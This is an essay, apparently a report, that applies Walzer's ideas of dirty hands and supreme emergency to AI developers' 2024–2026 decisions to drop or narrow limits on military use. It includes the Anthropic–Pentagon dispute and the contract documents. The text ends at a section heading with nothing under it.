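# Dirty hands reasoning in AI developers' decisions to work with militaries

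## The ideas of dirty hands and supreme emergency

In moral and political philosophy, a person has dirty hands when they do something that is right, all things considered, but still a moral wrong of which they are guilty. The idea goes back to Machiavelli, and the American political theorist Michael Walzer gave it its modern form in *Political Action* (1973), taking the name from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. Walzer later added the idea of supreme emergency, a danger so near and so grave to a whole community that it may override even basic moral prohibitions, such as the one against killing civilians.

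Philosophers developed both ideas with politicians and generals in mind. Since 2024, similar arguments have appeared in AI development. Several leading developers have dropped or narrowed their commitments, meaning limits on military or surveillance use that they had published or written into contracts, often on the ground that democracies must not fall behind authoritarian rivals. Not every defence of such a decision is a dirty hands defence. Some people think the military work is not wrong at all, and others think that no rival's progress could release a company from its word. Telling these positions apart requires a fairly exact account of dirty hands and supreme emergency, and of what anyone who appeals to either must show.

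### Right to do, and still wrong

Walzer was replying to a symposium on the rules of war in which three philosophers disagreed about whether anyone can face a choice between two wrong courses of action. Thomas Nagel thought this could happen when someone has to choose between upholding an important moral principle and preventing a looming disaster. R. B. Brandt thought careful calculation would always find a right answer. R. M. Hare thought the conflict disappears once a person reasons at a higher level than the simple precepts of a moral upbringing. Walzer took Nagel's worry seriously and illustrated it with two examples.

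One of Walzer's examples assumes that the better candidate ought to win an election. He can win only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local fixer who controls votes, to grant school construction contracts over the next four years. The candidate is reluctant. He may wonder whether the campaign or his own ambition makes the bargain tempting, or he may simply think it dishonest. Some of his supporters back him because they think he doesn't make such deals. Walzer thinks that if enough depends on the election, the supporters should hope he overcomes his scruples. They should also want him in particular to make the deal, because he has those scruples. Afterwards he will believe he is guilty, and Walzer thinks he will be right.

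In the other, more brutal example, a politician wins office on a pledge to end a colonial war and flies to the colonial capital to negotiate. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city, set to go off within twenty-four hours. His officials hold a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the bombs are, and they ask the politician to authorise torture. He believes that torture is wrong, "not just sometimes, but always", and said so often and angrily during his campaign, but he gives the order. Walzer thinks he has committed a moral crime, and that he can show he is good enough for the job only by admitting his guilt and bearing it.

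Walzer holds that the leader's order to torture is both right and wrong. He does not mean that torture is normally wrong but acceptable on this occasion, or that the order is bad in one respect and good in another. As C. A. J. Coady explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, the whole act, in its context, has to be both wrong and not wrong. Walzer makes sense of this by saying that the rule stays in force while the leader overrides it. Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for the guilt, or the duty to answer and make amends, that persists after a justified wrong. Robert Nozick, whom Walzer cites, thought of it as a duty to make reparations.

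A dirty hands claim is easily mistaken for an ordinary excuse or an ordinary justification. Walzer takes the distinction between these from J. L. Austin. A person who offers an excuse typically admits a fault, while a person who offers a justification typically denies one. Hamlet's line to his mother, "I must be cruel only to be kind", has elements of both, since "must" pleads that he has no choice and "to be kind" points to the good he expects, but he doesn't deny being cruel. Similarly, a leader with dirty hands admits the fault and maintains that he chose correctly. Coady complains that this tends to collapse Austin's distinction, since a justified act needs no excuse. Tamar Meisels, who writes on terrorism and torture, keeps the excuse and gives up the justification. In practice, these claims differ in what the speaker thinks he owes afterwards. Someone who pleads that he had no choice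 wants understanding, someone who insists he made the right call considers the matter closed, and only someone with dirty hands thinks both that he made the right call and that he owes something for the wrong he did.

Dirty hands reasoning also differs from political realism, the school of international relations that E. H. Carr and Hans Morgenthau represent. Carr stated the realist view as "no ethical standards are applicable to relations between states". Coady's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two often conflated beliefs, that morality is relevant to every decision and that it always overrides other considerations. Realists tend to deny that morality is relevant to foreign policy at all. Dirty hands theorists accept that it is, and on one reading deny only that it is always overriding. On another reading, the conflict is within morality, between respect for rights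 and concern for consequences. Both readings leave the decision-maker with something to regret, which realism does not. An executive who thinks competition between states is not a moral matter is a realist and has no reason to appeal to dirty hands.

Walzer is least sure about what should happen after the act. Machiavelli's prince wins glory if he succeeds, but Machiavelli doesn't say what the prince thinks of himself. Max Weber's tragic politician suffers for his crimes but decides his own punishment, and Walzer suspects such people of masochism or hypocrisy or both. The assassins in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins* kill and then accept execution. Walzer prefers Camus's view because it forces people to imagine a penalty that fits the crime. He compares it to civil disobedience, in which a person breaks the law for moral reasons and accepts punishment by the state. But nobody stands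 ready to punish a politician who breaks a moral rule for reasons of state, and Walzer has nothing better to offer than "philosophic reiteration and political activity".

### Supreme emergency

The phrase "supreme emergency" is Winston Churchill's. Early in the Second World War, as First Lord of the Admiralty, he used it to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway to cut off shipments of Swedish iron ore to Germany. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) thinks Churchill was wrong to use it then, because the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and the British were hoping for a quick victory, not trying to stave off defeat. Walzer calls this "overriding at the first minute rather than the last". Britain laid the mines on April 8, 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day, and its ore supply was safe for the rest of the war.

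Walzer found an argument worth keeping behind the rhetoric, and he gave it two criteria that must both hold. The danger must be imminent, and it must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind". He was writing against what he calls the back-to-the-wall argument, which he found in a 1932 statement by the British politician Stanley Baldwin that a man who is about to die will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer answers that people often have a duty to accept risks, even of death, and do not always attack the innocent to save themselves. He adds that defeat can range from a small loss of territory or an indemnity to the murder of millions. A country that faces only the loss of a province therefore does not meet the second criterion, even if its back is to the wall.

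Walzer's main example of a danger grave enough to count as a supreme emergency is Nazism, which he thinks threatened everything decent in human life. He also accepts, "though not without hesitation and worry", that a threat to one nation alone would be enough, and he admits that he cannot fully explain why. Individuals may not kill innocent people to save themselves. If a nation may, the reason can hardly be the number of people saved, since large nations would then have more rights than small ones. He falls back on the claim that "a world where entire peoples are enslaved or massacred is literally unbearable".

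Walzer builds this argument for the case of Britain's bombing of German cities. In June 1940 a directive ordered British crews to identify their targets and ruled out indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, crews were told simply to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 they had orders to aim at built-up areas and not at dockyards or aircraft factories. Part of the reason was technical. According to a 1941 study, only a third of the planes that attacked their targets dropped their bombs within five miles of them. The policy killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. Walzer rejects reprisal and revenge as reasons for it, but he takes seriously the military argument as it stood between the summer of 1940 and the summer of 1942, when Germany was winning everywhere and bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon.

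Walzer treats the decision as a wager of a certain crime, the killing of innocent people, against an immeasurable evil, a Nazi triumph. The leader must have no other way to avoid the evil, nor a reasonable chance of one. He must have studied the case, taken the best advice and looked for alternatives, and his sense of the danger must not be "hysterical or self-serving". The more certain defeat looks without the bombing, the better the case for it, though Walzer declines to put numbers on the odds. He admits that a leader could win the wager and still have been wrong, because the crime may have been unnecessary. The conditions can also stop being met. Churchill acknowledged that by July 1942 the Soviet and American war efforts had opened other possibilities, and Walzer holds that most of the killing came after that point. Coady (2018), in *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*, moves the end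 of the emergency back to the summer of 1940, when the Battle of Britain removed the likelihood of an invasion. If Coady is right, the argument applies to very little of the bombing, even on Walzer's own terms.

The people in Walzer's book who most resemble technology developers are the scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, who urged President Roosevelt to match Nazi Germany's work on an atomic bomb. Walzer accepts that they faced a supreme emergency of their own. It ended in November 1944, when they learned that the German scientists had made little progress, but the programme they had helped to start continued. They had no political power and could not control how the bomb was used once their work was done. The United States dropped it on Japan, which in Walzer's view had never posed a threat like that of Nazi Germany.

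Near the end of the same book, Walzer ties supreme emergency to dirty hands. He says commanders who kill the innocent because they must are "murderers, though in a good cause", and that this has to be acknowledged. His example is Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, which is awkward because Walzer thinks most of the bombing campaign was plainly criminal. Harris received no peerage after the war, and Westminster Abbey had a plaque for the dead pilots of Fighter Command but none for his. Walzer thinks it would have been better if Churchill had told the country about the wrongs done to secure its survival. In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Bellamy (2022) reports the philosopher Brian Orend's bleaker view that supreme emergency is a moral tragedy, in which every available option is a severe violation. Walzer, by contrast, thinks the leader has a right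 choice but is guilty for making it.

### From the ward boss to communal death

In Walzer's 1973 account, a leader could dirty his hands when the stakes were fairly ordinary. Walzer (1988) narrowed this in *Emergency ethics*, a lecture for the US Air Force Academy that he republished in 2004. In the 2004 text a leader may dirty his hands only if the community's continued existence is in question and the danger amounts to "communal death". Coady rightly calls this a dramatic shift. By the later standard, the deal with the ward boss is mere corruption, and the leader who tortures a prisoner to save the people in some apartment buildings has no defence either. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends the doctrine against its critics partly because it is so tightly confined.

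The tighter standard is still imprecise. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Coady objects that Walzer conflates the lives of a community's members with the survival of their way of life. Unlike a massacre, an occupation may wreck much of a community's way of life but leave its people able to cope, and Coady doubts that avoiding such an outcome could justify slaughtering the innocent. He also points out that a Nazi victory would probably not have meant genocide for the British, even though Walzer developed his theory from their case.

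On the 1973 version, a company director could defend work with a military as a wrong worth committing for an important end. He would not have to show that his country faced destruction, but he would have to admit to the wrong, and a modest end would justify only a modest wrong. On the later version, he would have to show an imminent threat to the community's existence. He may be tempted to combine the weaker requirement of the early version with the broad permission of supreme emergency, and so treat an ordinary worry about competitors like the danger Britain faced in 1940. However, Walzer's strictest threshold concerns the deliberate killing of innocent people. Breaking a published promise is a much smaller wrong, though how much smaller depends on what the promise was meant to prevent.

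### Utilitarian, absolutist and threshold replies

Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, think the leader has nothing to be guilty about. Kai Nielsen, who disavowed utilitarianism but argued in much the same way, holds that the leader faces two evils and should pick the lesser, and that he will feel guilty without being guilty. Walzer had already considered a subtler version of this reply, on which guilt feelings are useful because they stop people from breaking good rules too readily. He answers that the feeling is unlikely to survive this explanation, since a man who believes his guilt is merely useful has no reason to think himself guilty. He also describes a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. If the execution is rightful, the blanks spare innocent men some needless pain. But if one of them believes the victim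 is innocent and takes part anyway for some overriding reason, the blanks can comfort him only if he never seriously held that belief. The two sides disagree about whether guilt in such a case reflects a real wrong, and it is hard to see what could settle that.

Absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, removes the paradox from the opposite direction by holding that the leader should refuse and that his hands are then clean. Absolutists such as Aquinas and Kant still weighed consequences, but they allowed no exceptions to a few prohibitions. Walzer objects that, at the point of disaster, absolutism amounts to "a refusal to think about what it means for the heavens to fall". Coady is more sympathetic. He recalls the diary of Hanna Levy-Haas, a survivor of the Belsen concentration camp, who argued there with a fellow prisoner who thought that the need to survive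 had suspended morality. She replied that this would mean betraying her principles to save her skin, which suggests that the loss of moral integrity can itself be part of the ruin. Another concern is what happens once people allow exceptions. The philosopher Henry Shue, a strong opponent of torture, at first conceded that it might be permissible in extreme circumstances. He later dismissed the ticking-bomb stories behind that concession as "dreamland" and opposed torture in practice without exception.

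Threshold deontology falls between the two. It holds that moral prohibitions bind until the harm of obeying them passes some very high level. It permits the same acts as Walzer in the same sort of disaster, and it is probably what many people mean by a necessary evil. Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, takes roughly this view, but finds Walzer's threshold too vague and proposes a stricter one. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, also takes roughly this view, and argues that supreme emergency needs no special rules because it is only an important case under the familiar rules for when violating some people's rights is justified. Unlike Walzer, threshold deontologists hold that the prohibition no longer binds past the threshold, so violating it then is not wrong. Coady notes that W. D. Ross, who thought of duties as considerations to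 weigh against one another, allowed for "compunction" about an overridden duty but not for shame or repentance. Ross also thought there was sometimes a further duty to make up for the overridden one somehow. This brings him fairly close to Nozick's reparations, and a threshold theorist who accepts such a duty may owe much the same amends as Walzer's guilty politician, despite having done nothing wrong.

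### The emergency test

Walzer set out his conditions in three works, and his critics have added to them. This report combines them into six questions for anyone who claims an emergency, and calls the list the emergency test.

1. How grave is the danger? The question is Walzer's own, from 1977. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, takes up what the relevant stakes are, a point that Walzer's talk of communal death leaves open.
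2. How near is it? This too is Walzer's. In Coleman's restatement, the state must be the victim of aggression and about to lose the war.
3. Is the act necessary? Walzer's wager is off if there is even a reasonable chance of another way.
4. Will it work? Walzer asks this, but he lets a leader act without knowing the odds. He was firmer in a later paper, where he imagined Jewish militants attacking German civilians in the 1940s and thought it excusable only if the attacks were likely to stop the mass murder.
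5. Who decides? Here the critics do most of the work. Walzer writes of soldiers and statesmen and largely takes their authority for granted. Coady asks why a political community should have a privilege that families and stateless groups lack, and Waldron considers whether a country's enemies could use the same argument.
6. Who answers for it? Walzer has pressed this since 1973. Stephen de Wijze adds that leaders and citizens owe restitution to the victims, and Coady that anyone who pleads necessity must try to change the circumstances that produced it, or the plea "should ring hollow".

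A dirty hands claim fails if the danger is slight or distant, or if the act is unnecessary or futile. A claimant who cannot answer the question of responsibility may still have chosen correctly, but is then offering an ordinary justification and should not call it dirty hands. It is less clear how the question of who decides bears on the claim, because a person without authority might still recognize the danger.

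### Spattered hands

All of this assumes an agent who does the wrong himself, but aid agencies can contribute to wrongs that others commit. In refugee camps in the Congo, armed factions exploited the food and medicine that agencies brought. The agencies could leave and abandon people in need, or stay and help to prolong the violence. Such cases are often called dirty hands, a label that the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein, in *Between Samaritans and States*, thinks is wrong because the agencies do not themselves intentionally do harm to bring about a greater good. She proposes "spattered hands", because the dirt comes from what other people do. She advises the agencies to choose their compromises mainly by the overall consequences, including those that a precise cost-benefit analysis cannot capture.

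In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu argues that Walzer was mistaken to reserve dirty hands for intentional killing. He argues that people who go ahead knowing that innocents will die as a result also face the problem, even if they don't intend those deaths.

A company that supplies AI to a military may fit Rubenstein's description better than Walzer's, because it builds the software and officers decide what to do with it. But the fit is loose. The aid agencies never meant the militias to have the food, whereas the company intends the military to have its product and is paid for it. The company also decides whether to keep its commitments. If breaking one is wrong, the wrong is the company's own act, which the idea of spattered hands does not cover.

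## What AI developers promised, what they changed and the reasons they gave

Three large American AI developers once had public rules against some or all military use of their systems. OpenAI and Meta banned military use in general terms, while Google ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance but allowed other work for armed forces. All three changed their rules between January 2024 and February 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened its systems to US defence agencies in the same period but kept certain limits, which led to a public dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

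### The early promises and their end

Google made its promise under pressure from its own staff. It had developed AI that analysed drone footage for the US military, as part of a programme called Project Maven. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the following month. In June, Google published seven principles and a list of applications it would not "design or deploy". The list had four items:

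- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that breaks international norms
- technologies meant for purposes that conflict with international law and human rights

Only the first item, unlike the ban on weapons, allowed exceptions. Google said it would go ahead despite a material risk of harm if the benefits substantially outweighed it. Google called its principles "concrete standards" that would govern its business decisions, but also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn". It never promised to avoid all military work, and named cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue as work it would continue.

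OpenAI's ban was broader. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policies forbade activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version told users not to harm themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example of harm, but it no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the change, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI describes that day's update only as clearer and more service-specific guidance.

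Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. In a second email he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Army Technology published a fuller statement, in which the spokesperson said it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" use would have allowed such projects. Felix also said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop weapons or injure people. At that point, OpenAI allowed military customers but not weapons development. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology whom The Intercept consulted, doubted that anyone could separate military work from weapons, because a weapon depends on the command and control systems around it.

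Meta kept its ban on military use of Llama, its family of freely downloadable language models, but made an exception to it. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* barred military, warfare and espionage applications. On November 4, 2024, Meta approved use by US agencies and defence contractors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the partners. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) gave examples that ranged from handling aircraft maintenance documents to planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities, but he did not mention the ban. According to BOOM's *Meta Grants US Government Access to Llama AI, Contradicting Policy*, the exception reportedly also covered security agencies in Britain,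 Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and it came three days after Reuters reported that China had adapted Llama for military use. The ban remains in the copy of the Llama 4 policy at ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, so it still applies to anyone Meta has not exempted.

According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic began around the same time to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through government contractors, while keeping its bans on weapons and cyberattacks. By 2026 the company listed cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude. Either Anthropic had softened its ban on cyberattacks by then, or the ban had never covered the government's own operations.

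In February 2025, Google replaced the text of its 2018 principles with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. It announced the change in *Responsible AI*, a blog post mostly about its annual safety report. The new version dropped the list of applications Google would not pursue, but the announcement did not mention weapons or surveillance. Google still promised to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 principles had applied this test to only one of the four items on the list, but the 2025 version applied it to every project, including weapons.

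In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The office's head, Doug Matty, said AI was transforming the department's ability to support its troops and "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries" (Dawn, *US defence department awards contracts to Google, Musk's xAI*). All four companies were building prototypes for the US armed forces eighteen months after OpenAI dropped the words "military and warfare".

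### The dispute of 2026

The argument then moved from whether developers would work with the military to whether they could set any conditions. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed a memorandum on AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the name the US Department of Defense has used since 2025. It opened with President Trump's policy of "global Artificial Intelligence (AI) dominance" and required AI contracts to let the military put models to any lawful use. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda from that day, which Hegseth followed with a speech on January 12. He also announced a plan, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, to put xAI's Grok models on classified and unclassified networks. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military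 Power* took the plan as a sign of how fast the department meant to move.

The new term clashed with Anthropic's existing contract. Anthropic had been the first of the leading AI developers to put its models on the government's classified networks, and it had done so under terms that limited their use. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who once worked at OpenAI, pointed out that the Pentagon had read and accepted those terms before it changed its mind. Aaronson, in *Remarks at UT on the Pentagon/Anthropic situation*, sided openly with Anthropic and said he had no inside knowledge, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar account. In February the department told the company that it would contract only with developers who accepted any lawful use. If Anthropic kept its limits, the department threatened to do three things:

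- remove Claude from its systems
- label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that could endanger national security
- invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to force the limits out

Amodei answered in public on February 26 with *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He began by saying it was of "existential importance" for the United States and other democracies to defend themselves with AI. He listed what Claude already did for the military, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions,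 and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

He then refused on two points, for different reasons. He wrote that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. His example was that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He thought fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected to them mainly because, in his view, today's models are not reliable enough to run them and the guardrails they need do not exist. Anthropic had offered to help the department with research on reliability, but the department had not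 accepted.

Amodei wrote that two of the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to national security. In any case, he said, "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier and promised a smooth handover if it did.

On February 27, Trump posted that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, Hegseth posted that the company was a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon and OpenAI announced a deal. Aaronson recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier written online that he agreed with Anthropic's limits.

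A day later OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes part of the contract and lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract wording is narrower than the list. The military may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the restriction on autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI argued that its protection came from several layers. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, which it thought ruled out autonomous weapons. It would also run its own safety filters and keep its own security-cleared staff involved. It maintained, too, that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so the government could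 not widen its permissions later by changing them.

After public criticism, OpenAI announced further terms on March 2. These ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data, the practice Amodei had described. They also excluded intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency unless OpenAI signed a new agreement with them. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only fragments of the contract, so outsiders could not check its claims.

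If the two companies' limits were the same, it is still not obvious why OpenAI could sign and Anthropic could not. Aaronson reported what he called the experts' best guess, that Anthropic wanted the prohibitions written into the contract, while OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and took the law to rule out the same things. That explanation fits the published clause on autonomous weapons well. It fits the surveillance clause less well, because since March 2 that clause has contained its own prohibition, though the prohibition begins "Consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had been unable to reach a deal, and that it had asked the government to offer the same terms to every developer and to settle things with Anthropic.

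Anthropic received the formal letter designating it a supply chain risk on March 4. Amodei replied the next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), that the label covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Department of War contracts, and that the company would challenge it in court. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the changeover because the country was engaged in major combat operations, and stressed that the two sides had far more in common than differences. In late March a federal court provisionally blocked the department's measures (Business Law Today, *When Deft Hands Are Needed*), and a judge overturned the label in August.

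The Pentagon meanwhile signed up Anthropic's competitors. On May 1 it announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. DW listed them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) and the start-up Reflection. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* added Oracle and gave the agreed scope as "lawful operational use". The department was already bound to follow its policies on autonomous weapons and to respect Americans' constitutional rights, and an unnamed source cited in Whitford's (2026) *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight* said it undertook to do both.

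That week, hundreds of Google employees wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse classified work, arguing that secrecy would keep them from learning of any harmful use. Google had made a promise about weapons and surveillance after a petition in 2018, but this time it was among the companies in the announcement. The Miami Herald, which reported the letter, also quoted a Pentagon official as saying that some of the companies had active contracts, while others had only agreements, with formal contracts to come.

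### OpenAI's later rules

In July 2026 OpenAI set out general rules for work with governments in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), and said that the February restrictions were consistent with them. But the new wording on weapons is looser. In February OpenAI ruled out directing autonomous weapons systems. In July it ruled out systems that choose and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization" and operating limits that people have set. By OpenAI's account, appropriate human judgment requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, but does not require a person to decide on each action. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed" but call for closer scrutiny, and OpenAI no longer distinguishes between offensive and defensive operations.

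Some parts of the July principles are stricter than anything in the published contract. OpenAI asks whether a human reviewer can really intervene or would merely defer to the system, and it defines domestic surveillance to include inferring sensitive traits about people to disadvantage them. The February contract still applies to the work it covers. But the July principles leave room for OpenAI to support a weapon that picks its own targets within limits set by a commander, which a reader who knew only the February list would not expect.

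The version of OpenAI's usage policies in force since November 20, 2026 finishes separating the rules for the public from those for the state. Ordinary users may not use OpenAI's services for any weapons, including conventional ones. National security and intelligence customers need approval, and OpenAI may grant them exceptions that cover only the approved partner, use and conditions.

### The published contracts

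For most of 2026, people outside the companies and the Pentagon had to rely on what the two sides chose to release. In September, The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The documents, many of them heavily redacted, cover the July 2025 agreements with all four companies and later amendments, but only one, OpenAI's, deals with deployment on classified networks.

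Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that the companies had agreed to build prototypes, not just sell software. The prototypes were to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes that included warfighting and intelligence. All four agreements also provided for a two-way exchange of information. According to an extract in the AI Now Institute's publication of the same title, the developers were to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", predicting the dangers of their own future models so that the department could avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, saw a conflict of interest in having companies report on the risks of their own products.

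The most contested wording concerns how often a model may refuse requests. Training and filters make language models refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that an updated contract, numbered P00003, required OpenAI to deliver, among other things, "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government had signed a separate document on February 6 recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003.

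OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in the contract. OpenAI told The Intercept that the document was an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had taken it out. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said days later that it was not final. A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Neither side has released the correct version. The contract update that OpenAI signed on February 27 has a section with the same heading, but the government has blacked out all of its text.

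The documents and OpenAI's own statement establish that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to this. Khlaaf took the phrase to mean few or no safeguards. That is possible, but OpenAI also describes filters that run separately from the model, and these could still apply to a model that rarely refuses. The Intercept is in a dispute with OpenAI, which it sued over copyright in 2024, but the documents came from the government.

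### The changes side by side

The table lists the six changes for which the developers' wording is known. It leaves out Google's and xAI's 2026 classified agreements, whose text neither company has published.

| Date | Developer | Old commitment | New wording | Stated reason | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No harm to oneself or others, with weapons as an example | Clearer rules; security work that fits its mission | None |
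| 2024 | Anthropic | Usage rules that included bans on weapons and cyberattacks | Claude open to US intelligence and defence agencies, both bans kept | Defence of democracies, in Amodei's 2026 account | None |
| November 4, 2024 | Meta | No military, warfare or espionage use of Llama | Ban kept, with an exception for US agencies and contractors | Competition with China; duty as an American company | None |
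| February 2025 | Google | No weapons; no surveillance that violates international norms | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks; respect for international law and human rights | Global competition, in which democracies should lead | None |
| February 27, 2026 | OpenAI | No use to develop or use weapons | "All lawful purposes", with limits tied to law and policy | Threats from adversaries; calming relations between the Pentagon and the developers | None in the published wording |
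| July 8, 2026 | OpenAI | No directing of autonomous weapons systems | No use of force without appropriate human judgment; targeting allowed under scrutiny | Changes in AI, in safeguards and in global threats | None |

No developer gave an end date for an exception or described a change in the world that would bring the old rule back. The closest thing to a time limit in the record applies to a prohibition, Amodei's refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons. He based it on what models can do today, so better models and proper guardrails could remove his objection.

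### The reasons they gave

The reasons fall into four groups, and most of the companies used more than one.

Nearly every document after January 2024 mentions danger from rivals, with varying force. Google spoke of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" without naming a country. Clegg named China, but much of his concern was commercial and technical. He expected a worldwide standard for open-source AI to emerge whether or not the United States took part, and he wanted it to be American. In February 2026, OpenAI pointed to adversaries who were building AI into their own systems. In July it described the danger as a shift in the global balance of power "against democratic governance, human rights, and the rule of law". Amodei used the strongest word, "existential", in a statement written to refuse part of what the military wanted.

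Meta and OpenAI also cite duty to their country, a reason that would hold even if no rival were catching up. Clegg wrote that Meta, as an American company that owed its success partly to American values, wanted to "play its part" in the country's safety and prosperity. OpenAI calls the United States its home jurisdiction and says this gives it "both a practical and civic reason" to work with American institutions, though it also says that its duty is to all of humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic both make the related claim that decisions about military force belong to the government, but they differ on what a company may decline to supply.

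OpenAI has relied most on the argument that working with the military gives it influence from inside. In 2024 its spokesperson said the new policy would give it "the ability to have these discussions" about national security work. In 2026 it argued that its engineers, filters and contract terms would protect its red lines better than usage policies alone, and that signing the contract would calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the industry. It expected to join a working group of AI developers, cloud companies and officials. In its July principles it said that working with agencies helps them and the bodies that oversee them understand what AI can and cannot do. Clegg made a similar argument, that American leadership would build transparency and accountability into the standards that other countries adopt.

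The companies say less about commerce than about their other reasons. Clegg mentioned economic growth, jobs and the spread of American models, and Google mentioned global growth, but both meant the wider economy rather than company revenue. OpenAI did not mention money in its account of the February deal. Amodei brought up revenue to say how much Anthropic had turned down. The July 2025 contracts were nevertheless worth up to $200 million to each company.

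Two of the explanations fit none of these groups. OpenAI first said, in January 2024, that it only wanted a clearer policy. Google said its 2018 list needed updating because AI had changed from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and because governments and standards bodies now publish their own frameworks. On either account, the company was revising a document and had no wrong to admit. None of the developers described its change as a wrong, necessary or otherwise. Amodei did apologise in March 2026, but only for the tone of an internal post that was leaked to the press.

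## The case that a geopolitical emergency justifies the change

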